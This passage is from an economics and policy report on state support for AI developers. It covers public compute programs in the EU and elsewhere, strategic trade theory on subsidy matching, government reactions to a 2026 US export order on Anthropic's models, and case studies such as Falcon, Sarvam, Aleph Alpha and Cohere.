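The EU also wants up to seven "gigafactories", much larger centers that private consortia would build and partly pay for. Startups, industrial companies, universities and public bodies could use them, according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026). Bidding closed on November 12, 2026. The EU expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and each site should open within 18 months of the contract signing.

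KSL's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* reported that each site would have at least 100,000 chips. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes more modest terms. Four smaller sites would each start with at least as many chips as the largest AI factory and then triple that number. Three larger sites would each start with up to twice as many chips as that factory and grow to at least four times as many. If that factory has 25,000 chips, the seven sites would have about 250,000 chips at first and 600,000 later, and only the three larger sites would reach 100,000 each.

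The EU could contribute up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, with national governments matching both sums. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noted that only about €1 billion was committed. The rest, and therefore the later growth, depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which member states are still negotiating.

The sites may also lack customers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Industry experts estimate that about 30 percent of current demand is for training models and 70 percent is for using existing ones, but the rules require an equal split. If that estimate is right, a shortage of chips is only part of the reason Europe has so few large developers.

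### The European Future AI Initiative

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a way to combine public computing capacity with private investment. EFAI will have its own laboratory and research staff, unlike an AI factory.

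The seven states are considering a contribution of 100 million chip-hours a year for five years. They plan to form a public consortium that would hold the computing time and own the laboratory, a nonprofit company. The laboratory would hire researchers, choose projects and divide the time among them, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders and write the allocation rules. Those rules will largely determine whether EFAI spreads its computing time over many teams or concentrates it on one model.

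The chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, have pledged about €800 million over five years, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The pledge includes computing time and engineering help as well as money, and the companies have not said how much cash the laboratory will get.

EFAI plans to work on models that predict how the physical world changes, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science, rather than mainly on another chatbot. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* described plans for a "world-leading" laboratory, with AI agents among its early priorities. The founders want open science but have not decided which licenses will apply to models and results. They expect to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

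### How much computing is 100 million chip-hours?

A year has 8,760 hours, so the proposed contribution equals

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running without pause. In practice, machines stop for repairs and wait between jobs, so the states would need more. If the chips were busy 80 percent of the time, they would need about 14,300.

That is a large share of Europe's public capacity, nearly half of what one of the largest AI factories could supply in a year. Unless governments buy more chips, other researchers will get less computing time.

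EFAI's 100 million chip-hours is a small amount by the standards of frontier developers. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4, which ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in July 2025, on a cluster of about 200,000 chips. A cluster of that size would use 100 million chip-hours in 21 days. Company clusters have grown since then, so this comparison understates the gap.

If EFAI put everything into a single training run, it could still build a substantial model. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 100 million hours would supply about

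4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Developers cannot spend their whole computing budget on a final training run. In the figures from Denain and Wu, final runs took between about 10 and 23 percent of research compute. At those shares, EFAI's largest model would use 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, even if one team got all the computing time. Grok-3's training had already used more than 10²⁶ operations by early 2025.

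Dividing the computing time equally among 20 teams would give each about 570 chips. If a team spent a fifth of its time on a final training run, that run would use about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below what the largest publicly trained models have used. The states haven't said which machines they would provide, and newer chips could raise these figures several times over.

### What public compute has produced

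Researchers have trained several large language models on public supercomputers. The table gives estimates of the training compute for three of them, calculated from parameter and token counts with the usual formula.

| Model | Year | Public machine | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | Jean Zay, France | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Apertus | 2025 | Alps, Switzerland | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
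| EuroLLM-22B | 2025 | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 22 billion | 5.4 × 10²³ |

BLOOM, from an international collaboration of about a thousand researchers, had slightly more parameters than OpenAI's GPT-3 but generally did worse on English tests. Apertus did well for a fully open model, one whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. None of the leading developers publishes that much, so researchers can study Apertus's training in more detail than that of a stronger model. In India, Sarvam used IndiaAI's chips to train a model with 105 billion parameters, which it presented in February 2026.

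None of these models is close to the frontier. At the end of October 2026, every developer within 30 points of the leader was American or Chinese, and the American ones rely on company clusters for their main models.

Public compute can still help a future developer get started. When Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy, for computing resources. Mistral also had private investors and rented chips from private providers, so it would probably have built the model anyway. It later needed more computing power than an ordinary public award could provide.

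No published study seems to compare who receives computing time across these programs. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) examines how the EU funds AI and discusses the difficulties of analyzing the data in part of the report. NAIRR publishes the names of its lead researchers and information about their awards, so someone could at least check whether a few universities get most of its computing time.

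### More researchers or more frontier developers

The best argument for these programs is that they let people outside the leading companies study AI, which takes far less computing than training a frontier model. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes. An award of 40,000 chip-hours would run those chips for more than three months, long enough to test the model's behavior or examine how it works internally.

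NAIRR's priorities include interpretability, security and trust, and it offers access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Researchers can therefore do useful safety work without creating another competitor to frontier developers. But more computing power doesn't let them examine the parameters of closed models.

Supporters also hope wider access will increase competition. According to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, large cloud providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI laboratories, which leaves smaller ones short of capacity. The article describes National Compute, a company that pools computing from several suppliers and planned to donate $100 million in credits to American government research. Its co-founder Anjney Midha wants "thousands" more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

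A donation of that size can help many researchers, but it would cover only about a day of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. At $2 per chip-hour, EFAI's proposed computing time would be worth $200 million a year, or about two days of that spending.

EFAI would hardly change the concentration of frontier compute either. With 11,400 H100s, it would have about 0.2 percent of the combined compute of the five American developers that Epoch AI measured. Counting it as a sixth developer would leave the effective number of developers at 4.5. These programs could still reduce concentration later if people who learn on public machines start companies, but private investors would have to provide most of the money.

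### Dependence on the same suppliers

A public program makes its users less dependent on cloud companies but may leave them just as dependent on chip companies. All of NAIRR's H100-class chips come from Nvidia. In October 2026, Nvidia promised $1 billion over five years for American science. Lilly (2026) argues in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* that the gift will lead the next generation of researchers to build mainly on Nvidia's hardware and software.

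Public buyers have alternatives to Nvidia chips. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, uses AMD chips. The American nonprofit Ai2 trained its first OLMo model once on LUMI and once on Nvidia chips, and the two versions performed about equally well. LUMI's successor will also use AMD chips and is scheduled to be deployed in the second half of 2027, according to AMD. In the United States, the NSF gave $5 million to a computing center in Texas to expand a system built on SambaNova chips (2026). That system runs trained models for researchers but doesn't train new ones.

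Buying from AMD reduces Europe's dependence on Nvidia but not on the United States. The EU's letters of intent for the gigafactories are with Nvidia, AMD and a third American company, Qualcomm. On the day of EFAI's launch, Ursula von der Leyen said at the Paris summit that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technologies over the previous year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. European governments can decide who gets time on their machines, but for now they can replace or expand them only if American export policy stays favorable.

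## How one state's policy prompts others to build their own

Premise 3 of the champion argument holds that foreign states will not answer a champion with firms of their own. Economists have modeled that decision since the early 1980s. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1985) showed that a country can gain by subsidizing a firm that competes abroad, because the firm takes a larger share of a profitable market. It also showed that exporting countries would all subsidize, although together they would do better if none did.

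### The subsidy game

*Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman, 1987) explains the idea with an invented example. Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe can each build a new 150-seat aircraft. Either company would earn 100 if it alone built the aircraft, but each would lose 5 if both did. Boeing has a head start and commits first, so Airbus stays out.

Now suppose that before Boeing commits, Europe promises Airbus 10 if it builds the aircraft, whatever Boeing does. Airbus is certain to produce, because it would earn 5 even with Boeing in the market (a loss of 5 plus the subsidy of 10). Boeing can see this and stays out to avoid a loss. Airbus then earns 110, of which taxpayers provided 10, so Europe gains 100 and America loses the same amount.

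Krugman's tables don't cover the case where America also pays a subsidy of 10, but the result follows from the same numbers. Each country's gain is its firm's profit minus the subsidy.

| | Europe pays nothing | Europe pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| America pays nothing | America 100, Europe 0 | America 0, Europe 100 |
| America pays 10 | America 100, Europe 0 | America −5, Europe −5 |

If both governments pay, both firms produce and report a profit of 5, but each country is 5 worse off than if it had no aircraft industry.

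A government in this game wants to subsidize only if the other one doesn't. Once America has firmly promised a subsidy, Europe does better to stay out and get 0 than to match it and lose 5. *Strategic Trade Policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) describes an almost identical game and concludes that its outcome is indeterminate.

Their second example does lead countries to match each other's subsidies. Both firms already export at a profit, and without subsidies each country gains 25. A country that subsidizes alone gains 35 and leaves the other with 5. If both subsidize, each gains 10. Each country gains more by subsidizing whether the other doesn't (35 rather than 25) or does (10 rather than 5), so both subsidize and end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding trade agreement could get both countries out of it.

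One state's champion can therefore deter a foreign one or provoke it, depending mainly on whether the market has room for both.

### What the game assumes

Krugman's example assumes that both firms sell only to other countries, so a country's interest is the same as its firm's profit. Each firm can only produce or stay out. The government knows all the profits in advance, and the firms believe it will pay the subsidy it promises. The subsidy also has to be large enough. If Europe offered 4 instead of 10, Airbus would still lose 1 against Boeing and stay out.

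Krugman did not think the example justified much intervention. If a market has room for four or five firms, competition has already removed most of the extra profit, and a subsidy mainly gives foreign customers lower prices. Governments also know too little about how large firms respond to each other. He cited a model by Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman in which the best policy changes from an export subsidy to an export tax when firms compete on price instead of quantity.

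Frontier AI differs from the example in two ways that make matching more likely. Several developers are already in the market, so a newcomer can survive without driving out the leader. A developer also has to pay for new models every year, which makes it hard for any government to deter other governments with a single commitment.

The example leaves out governments' desire for independence. Suppose each government values having a domestic producer at 20, whatever the producer earns. If both subsidize, each country now gets 15 (20 minus a loss of 5), while a country that stays out still gets 0. Both governments will therefore always subsidize, whereas without this desire the first subsidy deters the second. Together they gain only 30, compared with 120 if one country alone produced.

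In Krugman's example, Europe subsidizes Airbus because Boeing is ahead. America has not subsidized anyone, so Airbus's arrival would not strictly be reactive entry, meaning entry prompted by another state's policy.

*The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) recounts how European support for Airbus from 1970 on created a viable competitor to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, at the cost of massive subsidies on both sides. The subsidy dispute ended in World Trade Organization rulings that allowed the United States to impose $7.5 billion a year in countermeasures and the EU $4 billion. After McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997, there were again two large manufacturers, one of them European.

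### How often governments match subsidies

Evenett and colleagues also studied subsidies that China, the European Union and the United States introduced from 2021 to 2023. When one of the three subsidized a product, the probability that another would subsidize the same product within a year was 73.8 percent on average.

| First to subsidize | Follower | Matched within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| China | EU | 93% |
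| China | United States | 82% |
| United States | EU | 74% |
| EU | United States | 72% |
| EU | China | 66% |
| United States | China | 55% |

This figure does not show that the first subsidy caused the second. A government that subsidized a product every nine months on average, at random and without looking abroad, would produce a match within a year with probability

1 − e^(−12/9) ≈ 0.74

which is almost exactly the observed rate. Many of the matches also came quickly. The average was already about 63 percent after six months, which is not much time to design a program and get money for it, so governments had probably planned some of these subsidies before the foreign ones appeared.

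Martín Espejo (2026), in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, finds that matching has become more common. From 2009 to 2016, between a third and two-thirds of subsidies in the three economies came within a year of a foreign subsidy for the same product. Since 2020 the share has often been 60 to 80 percent. But more matches would be expected by chance, because the number of selective measures also rose, from about 1,100 a year before 2020 to almost 1,900. If subsidies grew in proportion and governments ignored each other, a matching rate of 50 percent would have risen to about 69 percent. In a later briefing, Martín Espejo notes that all three economies now direct most of their subsidies to the same narrow group of advanced and dual-use (civilian and military) technologies. They may be pursuing the same targets for similar reasons.

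A better test accounts for how often each country supports a product anyway. Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, used 34,248 measures from 2009 to 2023 and adjusted for lasting differences between countries and products and for events that affected a whole country or product in a given year. When a product's major exporters already had many measures in place, governments added fewer of their own in the earlier years but more in periods ending in 2021 or later. Evenett and colleagues attribute the change to policies that governments justified by citing national security or the need for secure supplies.

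This result is evidence that governments react to each other, but not firm evidence. When the data are split at 2020 and by country income, the link after 2020 is too weak to distinguish from zero in both richer and poorer countries. The data also mostly cover physical goods, and nobody seems to have calculated a matching rate for support to AI developers.

A government can also respond to a foreign subsidy by restricting imports of the subsidized product. In the 2024 study, a new import restriction followed a foreign subsidy within a year in 17 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the pair of economies. The equivalent for AI might be a rule that public bodies buy domestic models, which helps existing local developers but doesn't necessarily lead to new ones.

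### Three reasons to back a domestic developer

A government may back a developer because another state has backed one. Canada's finance minister defended the investment in Cohere by noting that other countries had their own AI champions. Or a government may fear that another state will cut off its access to foreign models. It may also have reasons that don't depend on another state's policy, such as jobs, its language, or anger at a foreign model's answer about disputed islands.

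Only the first reason counts directly against premise 3, which is about reactions to selective support. When a government responds to an export ban, its response shows that export bans create foreign developers, and a state could avoid that by backing a champion without restricting its exports. A government that acts for its own reasons would have funded a developer anyway.

Crises and shortages can prompt many industrial policies even when there is no foreign subsidy to respond to. Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, count at least 305 measures, including export bans on energy and fertilizer, that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East during its first two months.

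### The American order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export of its Fable and Mythos models. Fable 5 was the public version, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed for a limited group of users. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

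The letter cited two legal grounds. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a separate regulation that covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says using these grounds for a worldwide license requirement is unprecedented.

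The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. It had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access.

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could give users access to Fable 5's hacking abilities. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's head, Andy Jassy, had told officials about it. A senior White House official said export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the same standard would stop almost all new frontier models. Nearly 80 cybersecurity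 specialists asked the government to lift the order, arguing that other models could also find software flaws and that defenders needed the best ones.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

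On June 26 a second letter exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so the exemption did little for allied governments. The letter did not cover Fable 5, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the original order. The restriction on the Fable models had probably ended by November 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

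The order cut off access to a leading American developer's best product by taking it off the market, and had nothing to do with backing a champion. It came a little over three months after the Defense Department had declared the same company a supply-chain risk. Foreign reactions to the order are therefore weak evidence about how states respond when a rival government supports a company.

AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that Europeans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers comparable to Fable 5. If American support for a champion had already driven the other American developers from the frontier, the same export controls would have cut foreign users off from all of the best American models. So the more fully premise 2 holds, the more other states have to fear from a cutoff, which makes it harder for premise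 3 to hold.

### What other governments did

Within days, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the order showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it relies too heavily on particular models. But most of the programs that might look like responses to the order began earlier.

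| Program | First announced | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's sovereign compute strategy | 2024 | C$2 billion |
| EU gigafactories | February 2025 | Up to €5 billion from the EU, about €1 billion of it committed |
| South Korea's model contest | 2025 | About 530 billion won |
| Support for Cohere | Promised in 2025 | Up to C$1.6 billion, announced in 2026 |
| Japan's joint developer | December 2025 (press reports) | About ¥1 trillion over five years |
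| French government's Mistral-based model | June 16, 2026 | Not separately known; €655 million for AI that month |
| South Korea's frontier program | July 2026 | 4.7 trillion won requested |
| European Future AI Initiative | December 2, 2026 | 100 million chip-hours a year under consideration |

France responded fastest. On June 16, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the state would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology and that the domestic intelligence agency would replace the American software company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. He said France could not "rely solely on the goodwill of certain partners", according to *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026). The order probably influenced the timing of the announcement and certainly influenced how Lecornu explained it. But the French state had owned shares in Mistral since 2023, so the announcement gave more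 business to a company it already backed.

The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, covering chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software, earlier in June. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said Europe could not depend on others for technologies that keep hospitals and power grids running. The European Future AI Initiative came almost six months after the order, and on the day it launched, von der Leyen mentioned foreign restrictions on access. The order may have helped persuade the seven states, but the Commission's AI strategy of October 2025 had already called for a European initiative on frontier AI.

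Canada released its national strategy, *AI for All*, only days before the order. In it, the government promised to strengthen Canadian sovereignty and give Canadians "choices in the AI tools they use". Canada's public computing program dates from 2024, and in December of that year the government promised Cohere C$240 million toward computing capacity. The order may have helped Cohere find customers. Kim reports that Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI scientist, said the company was getting significant interest from abroad.

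Japan had subsidized computing for domestic model developers since 2024. In December 2025, six months before the order, the Japanese press reported that the economy ministry planned to provide about ¥1 trillion (roughly $6 billion) over five years for a new company that SoftBank, the AI developer Preferred Networks and others would form. The company would build a model with about a trillion parameters, partly for use in robots, and reduce dependence on American and Chinese models. Japan's plan combines several companies' efforts in one developer, while South Korea's contest began with five.

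### The South Korean case

South Korea provides the best evidence that the order led to a larger program. Its contest was already under way, and some had doubted that the country needed its own models when good foreign ones were available. On June 18 a science ministry official said the export controls had made attitudes more positive, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*.

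The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, proposed the frontier program on July 20 and said a model comparable to Mythos would need the program's 10,000 chips. Each team in the contest had the equivalent of 500 to 735. The Korea Times reported that he expected more governments to control their frontier models and said, "They're almost like nuclear weapons."

The timing and size of the increase and the minister's explanation all suggest that the order helped cause it. The order was probably not the only cause, since the ministry also cited the speed of progress at the frontier. A government that wanted Mythos's abilities for itself might have proposed a larger program even if Washington had never restricted access.

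### The weeks after Stargate

The announcement of Stargate on January 21, 2025, is a test of the first reason, because the American president publicly backed a leading developer. On February 9, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and compared it with Stargate. Two days later, von der Leyen presented a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €20 billion for the gigafactories.

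Macron's comparison suggests that Stargate influenced at least the size of the figure he wanted to present. But the announcements came at an AI summit in Paris that France had been preparing since the previous year. DeepSeek had also released its R1 model the day before the Stargate event, which gave governments another reason to act. Because the two events were so close together, it is impossible to separate their effects by timing alone.

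Most of the French money was private and meant for data centers, which can run American models as easily as French ones. The largest pledge, of €30 billion to €50 billion, came from the United Arab Emirates, whose fund MGX was also a planned shareholder in Stargate. A government can therefore respond to a foreign champion with a lot of investment and still not create a rival developer.

### From announcement to entry

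A new developer enters the competition only after someone has provided the money, obtained the chips, hired the staff and trained a model. Many announced programs stop well before that. AI Frontiers notes that the EU had scaled down its gigafactory plans and repeatedly delayed its Cloud and AI Development Act. When Bae described the Korean frontier program in July, he said that "nothing has been decided yet" and that his ministry was still trying to persuade the other ministries.

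Korea's parliament approved most of the requested money in December, less than five months after Bae's press conference. The ministry still has to choose a recipient, and the European Future AI Initiative won't begin work until 2027. No new frontier developer has appeared, but it is too early to conclude that the order had no effect on entry.

Some responses had more modest goals than building a frontier model. Bae also promised a security model for the public sector by the end of 2026. Developers would make it by fine-tuning existing Korean models on data about software flaws. Such a model could protect government systems from some attacks without putting pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI.

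### Buying access or pooling efforts

The rule for paying a second supplier, p × L > K, also applies to a government that fears a cutoff. Here K is the yearly cost of a domestic developer, p is the yearly chance of a cutoff, and L is the damage it would do. If a program costs $1 billion a year and a cutoff would cost the country $10 billion, the government should build if it thinks the yearly chance is above 10 percent. If other models could replace most of what the country lost, the damage might be only $2 billion, and the chance would have to be above 50 percent to justify building.

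The June order raised most governments' estimates of p but also showed that L was fairly small. AI Frontiers argues that Europe lost little in the short run because other American models remained available and open-weight models were only months behind. Defense against cyberattacks was the main exception, since an attacker with a better model may find flaws first. A chip executive quoted in The Asia Business Daily expected access to return soon but worried that Washington could restrict it again at any time.

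AI Frontiers suggests that European countries should host more of the computing capacity that American developers need. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for capacity, which shows how much a developer short of compute will pay. If American companies depended on European data centers, Washington would have more to lose by cutting Europe off. But the government imposed the June order even though the order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models. Officials who accept that much harm to an American company might also accept losing some foreign data centers.

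The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have another source of influence because they make equipment, memory and chips that American developers can't easily replace. Together, they could demand guaranteed access to frontier models in exchange for these supplies. They would first have to agree on what to demand, and each would be tempted to make its own deal with Washington.

AI Frontiers also favors investing in European models, despite the cost. It notes that Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, $125 billion, exceeded Germany's defense budget, yet Meta had still not matched OpenAI or Anthropic. It therefore recommends that governments pool their money, as four European countries did to build the Eurofighter jet.

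Pooling limits how many developers a cutoff can create. The commentary cites as an example the merger of Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which turned two companies into one. Seven states support the European Future AI Initiative, but it will add only one developer even if it fully succeeds.

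## Did state support change the number of frontier developers?

State support has increased the number of frontier developers only if there would be fewer of them without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the support, so researchers usually compare supported firms with similar unsupported ones. Aghion and colleagues had about a million observations of Chinese manufacturers for such a comparison. There are perhaps fifteen frontier AI developers, so misjudging one case can change the answer.

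Possible causes also overlap. *From sovereign AI to unicorn status* (Shrivastava, 2026) reported that the Indian developer Sarvam raised $234 million in mid-2026. The Indian government had already selected Sarvam to build a national model, and the American order of June 2026 had just cut off access to Anthropic's best models. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan called the order a "wake-up call". The investors may have responded to either event or to the company's progress.

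If private investors funded a developer partly because the government had chosen it, their money counts as private even though the state helped to attract it. Comparing public and private sums would then understate the state's role.

### Three tests

Three questions help to sort the cases:

1. Timing: was public money in place before the developer reached its best position?
2. Size: was that money large relative to private money?
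3. Comparison: did similar firms without it do as well?

The timing test is the most decisive, because money that arrives later can't have caused an earlier success. The size test is weaker, because a small sum can matter a lot when nobody else will pay. The comparison test depends on finding a similar firm, which is often hard in a country with only one developer.

If a government provides 60 percent of a startup's capital, and the startup then comes within 15 points of the leader while no unsupported firm of the same age gets within 40 points, the government probably added a frontier developer. But it may instead have picked a team that private investors would soon have funded.

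Most state-backed developers have entered the field by releasing a general-purpose model of their own, but very few have reached the frontier. Reaching it means coming within 15 points of the leader or, before 2025, coming close to the best model by the comparisons then in use.

### Falcon and Humain

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research center of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models. The largest, Falcon 180B, came out in September 2023 and has 180 billion parameters. Training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Falcon 180B ranked first among open models, slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 2, on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Hugging Face placed its performance between that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was then six months old.

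Falcon easily passes the first two tests, since the state paid for nearly everything. Training took about 7 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, which at $2 an hour would cost a modest $14 million or so. But Meta, which had no state sponsor, had released an open model almost as good two months earlier, so the UAE added a developer at a level that private funding could also reach.

The institute then turned to smaller models. Falcon 3, from December 2024, had at most 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1, from May 2025, had 34 billion. The UAE could have afforded much larger ones. Its investment fund MGX bought shares in OpenAI and xAI in late 2024, which suggests that the country preferred owning part of a leading developer to building one.

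Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain in May 2025, with the crown prince as chairman. That August, Humain released a chatbot based on ALLaM, a 34-billion-parameter Arabic model that a Saudi government agency had started developing. Humain has no model near the frontier. Most of its large deals are for chips and data centers, and in early 2026 it invested $3 billion in xAI. Saudi state support has probably done more to help xAI, an existing American developer, than to increase the number of frontier developers.

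A planning model by Singh and Sengupta offers one reason why chips alone may not produce a strong national model. It measures a country's control over its models, M, on a scale from 0 to 1:

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

In this formula, x is spending on models, a is how well that spending turns into ability, D and C are the country's capacities in data and compute (also from 0 to 1), and θ is how much data and compute reinforce each other. A country with C = 0.9 and D = 0.2 has a product DC of 0.18, while one with 0.55 in each has about 0.30. Good Arabic training data is much scarcer than English data, so Saudi Arabia may resemble the first country. The formula is an assumption, and Singh and Sengupta don't estimate θ from data on real models.

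### Sarvam

In May 2025, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, its first large model since the IndiaAI Mission selected it. The model was a version of Mistral Small tuned for Indian languages, and critics asked how a model built on a French one could be sovereign. Sarvam responded in February 2026 with its 105-billion-parameter model, built from scratch. The company said the new model beat DeepSeek-R1 on certain benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *Why Sarvam's new 105B model marks a shift* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 was 13 months old by then, so Sarvam was more than a year behind even by its own account.

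The size test gives a very wide range for the state's share of Sarvam's resources. If Sarvam used its 4,096 chips for six months, it received about 18 million chip-hours, worth $36 million at $2 each. It had raised a little over $40 million before its selection, and it raised $345 million in 2026, according to *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026). The state's share is about 9 percent if none of the 2026 money depended on the government's choice, and about 90 percent if all of it did.

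Sarvam's investors were probably paying for more than the government's approval. Within weeks of choosing Sarvam, the government also chose Soket AI, Gnani and Gan AI. Yet these three and all the other startups building AI for Indian languages, excluding Sarvam, together raised only $54 million in 2026. The comparison isn't clean, because Sarvam had received far more chips than the three.

### Apertus and other public models

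The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing center in September 2025. The state paid for nearly all of it. Its developers reported results roughly level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized model then more than a year old. Ai2, an American nonprofit, had already trained comparable fully open models mainly on private donations. Apertus therefore also fails the comparison test, although its developers never promised to reach the frontier.

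Many other governments have paid for models on this scale or smaller. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) surveyed such projects in January 2025. Brazil had set aside $200 million for a national language model, and the survey put the Bulgarian government's investment in BgGPT at $100 million. BgGPT beat ChatGPT on some Bulgarian school exams. Several national projects only adapted open models such as Meta's Llama.

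### Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, came closest to the frontier in its early years. Its 2022 Luminous models were about as good as GPT-3, which was already two years old. In late 2023, the company announced a funding round of more than $500 million from Schwarz Group (Lidl's owner), Bosch, SAP and others. According to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, part of that was research funding and business commitments rather than equity. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, puts Aleph Alpha's venture funding at about $126 million.

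Public bodies in Germany supported Aleph Alpha mainly as customers. The company had contracts with the federal digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, but these did not keep it competing with frontier developers. In September 2024 it stopped building ever-larger language models and began selling software that could run other companies' models. Schwarz Group gained influence over the company, founder Jonas Andrulis lost his position as chief executive in October 2025, and about 50 employees lost their jobs in early 2026.

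The Decoder partly blames Germany and the EU, which ignored early calls for a European alternative and acted only after American companies had divided up the market. Earlier money might well have kept Aleph Alpha training large models. It is less likely that the market was already closed to new developers, because DeepSeek started four years after Aleph Alpha and came close to the frontier in January 2025.

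In April 2026, Canada's Cohere agreed to take over Aleph Alpha. Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to get about 10 percent of the combined company, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*. At the reported valuation of $20 billion, their stake would be worth about $2 billion on paper, so they did not lose everything when Aleph Alpha left the frontier race. The companies signed the agreement in September, and by mid-November the merger was in its final stages, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). Aleph Alpha still develops some models. A news agency report, *Aleph Alpha* (2026), describes its new language model Kolibri, meant for public administration and industry.

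Cohere was most competitive before it received large state support, so that support can't explain its peak. In April 2024, its Command R+ model drew level with the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers. Canada's first large support came that December. By October 2026 Cohere was far behind the leaders, though its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, still called it one of the very few companies "building frontier AI technology at a global scale", according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*.

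Canada's new investment in Cohere begins a fairer test of whether state support can add a frontier developer. The C$1.6 billion is about 23 percent of the C$7 billion that Cohere (2026) hopes to raise, and would buy about 4.5 percent of the company at the target valuation. In return, Cohere must spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing in Canada by 2030, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). At Epoch AI's figure for typical data center costs, that would pay for about 32 megawatts of capacity, less than 2 percent of what OpenAI had running at the end of 2025.

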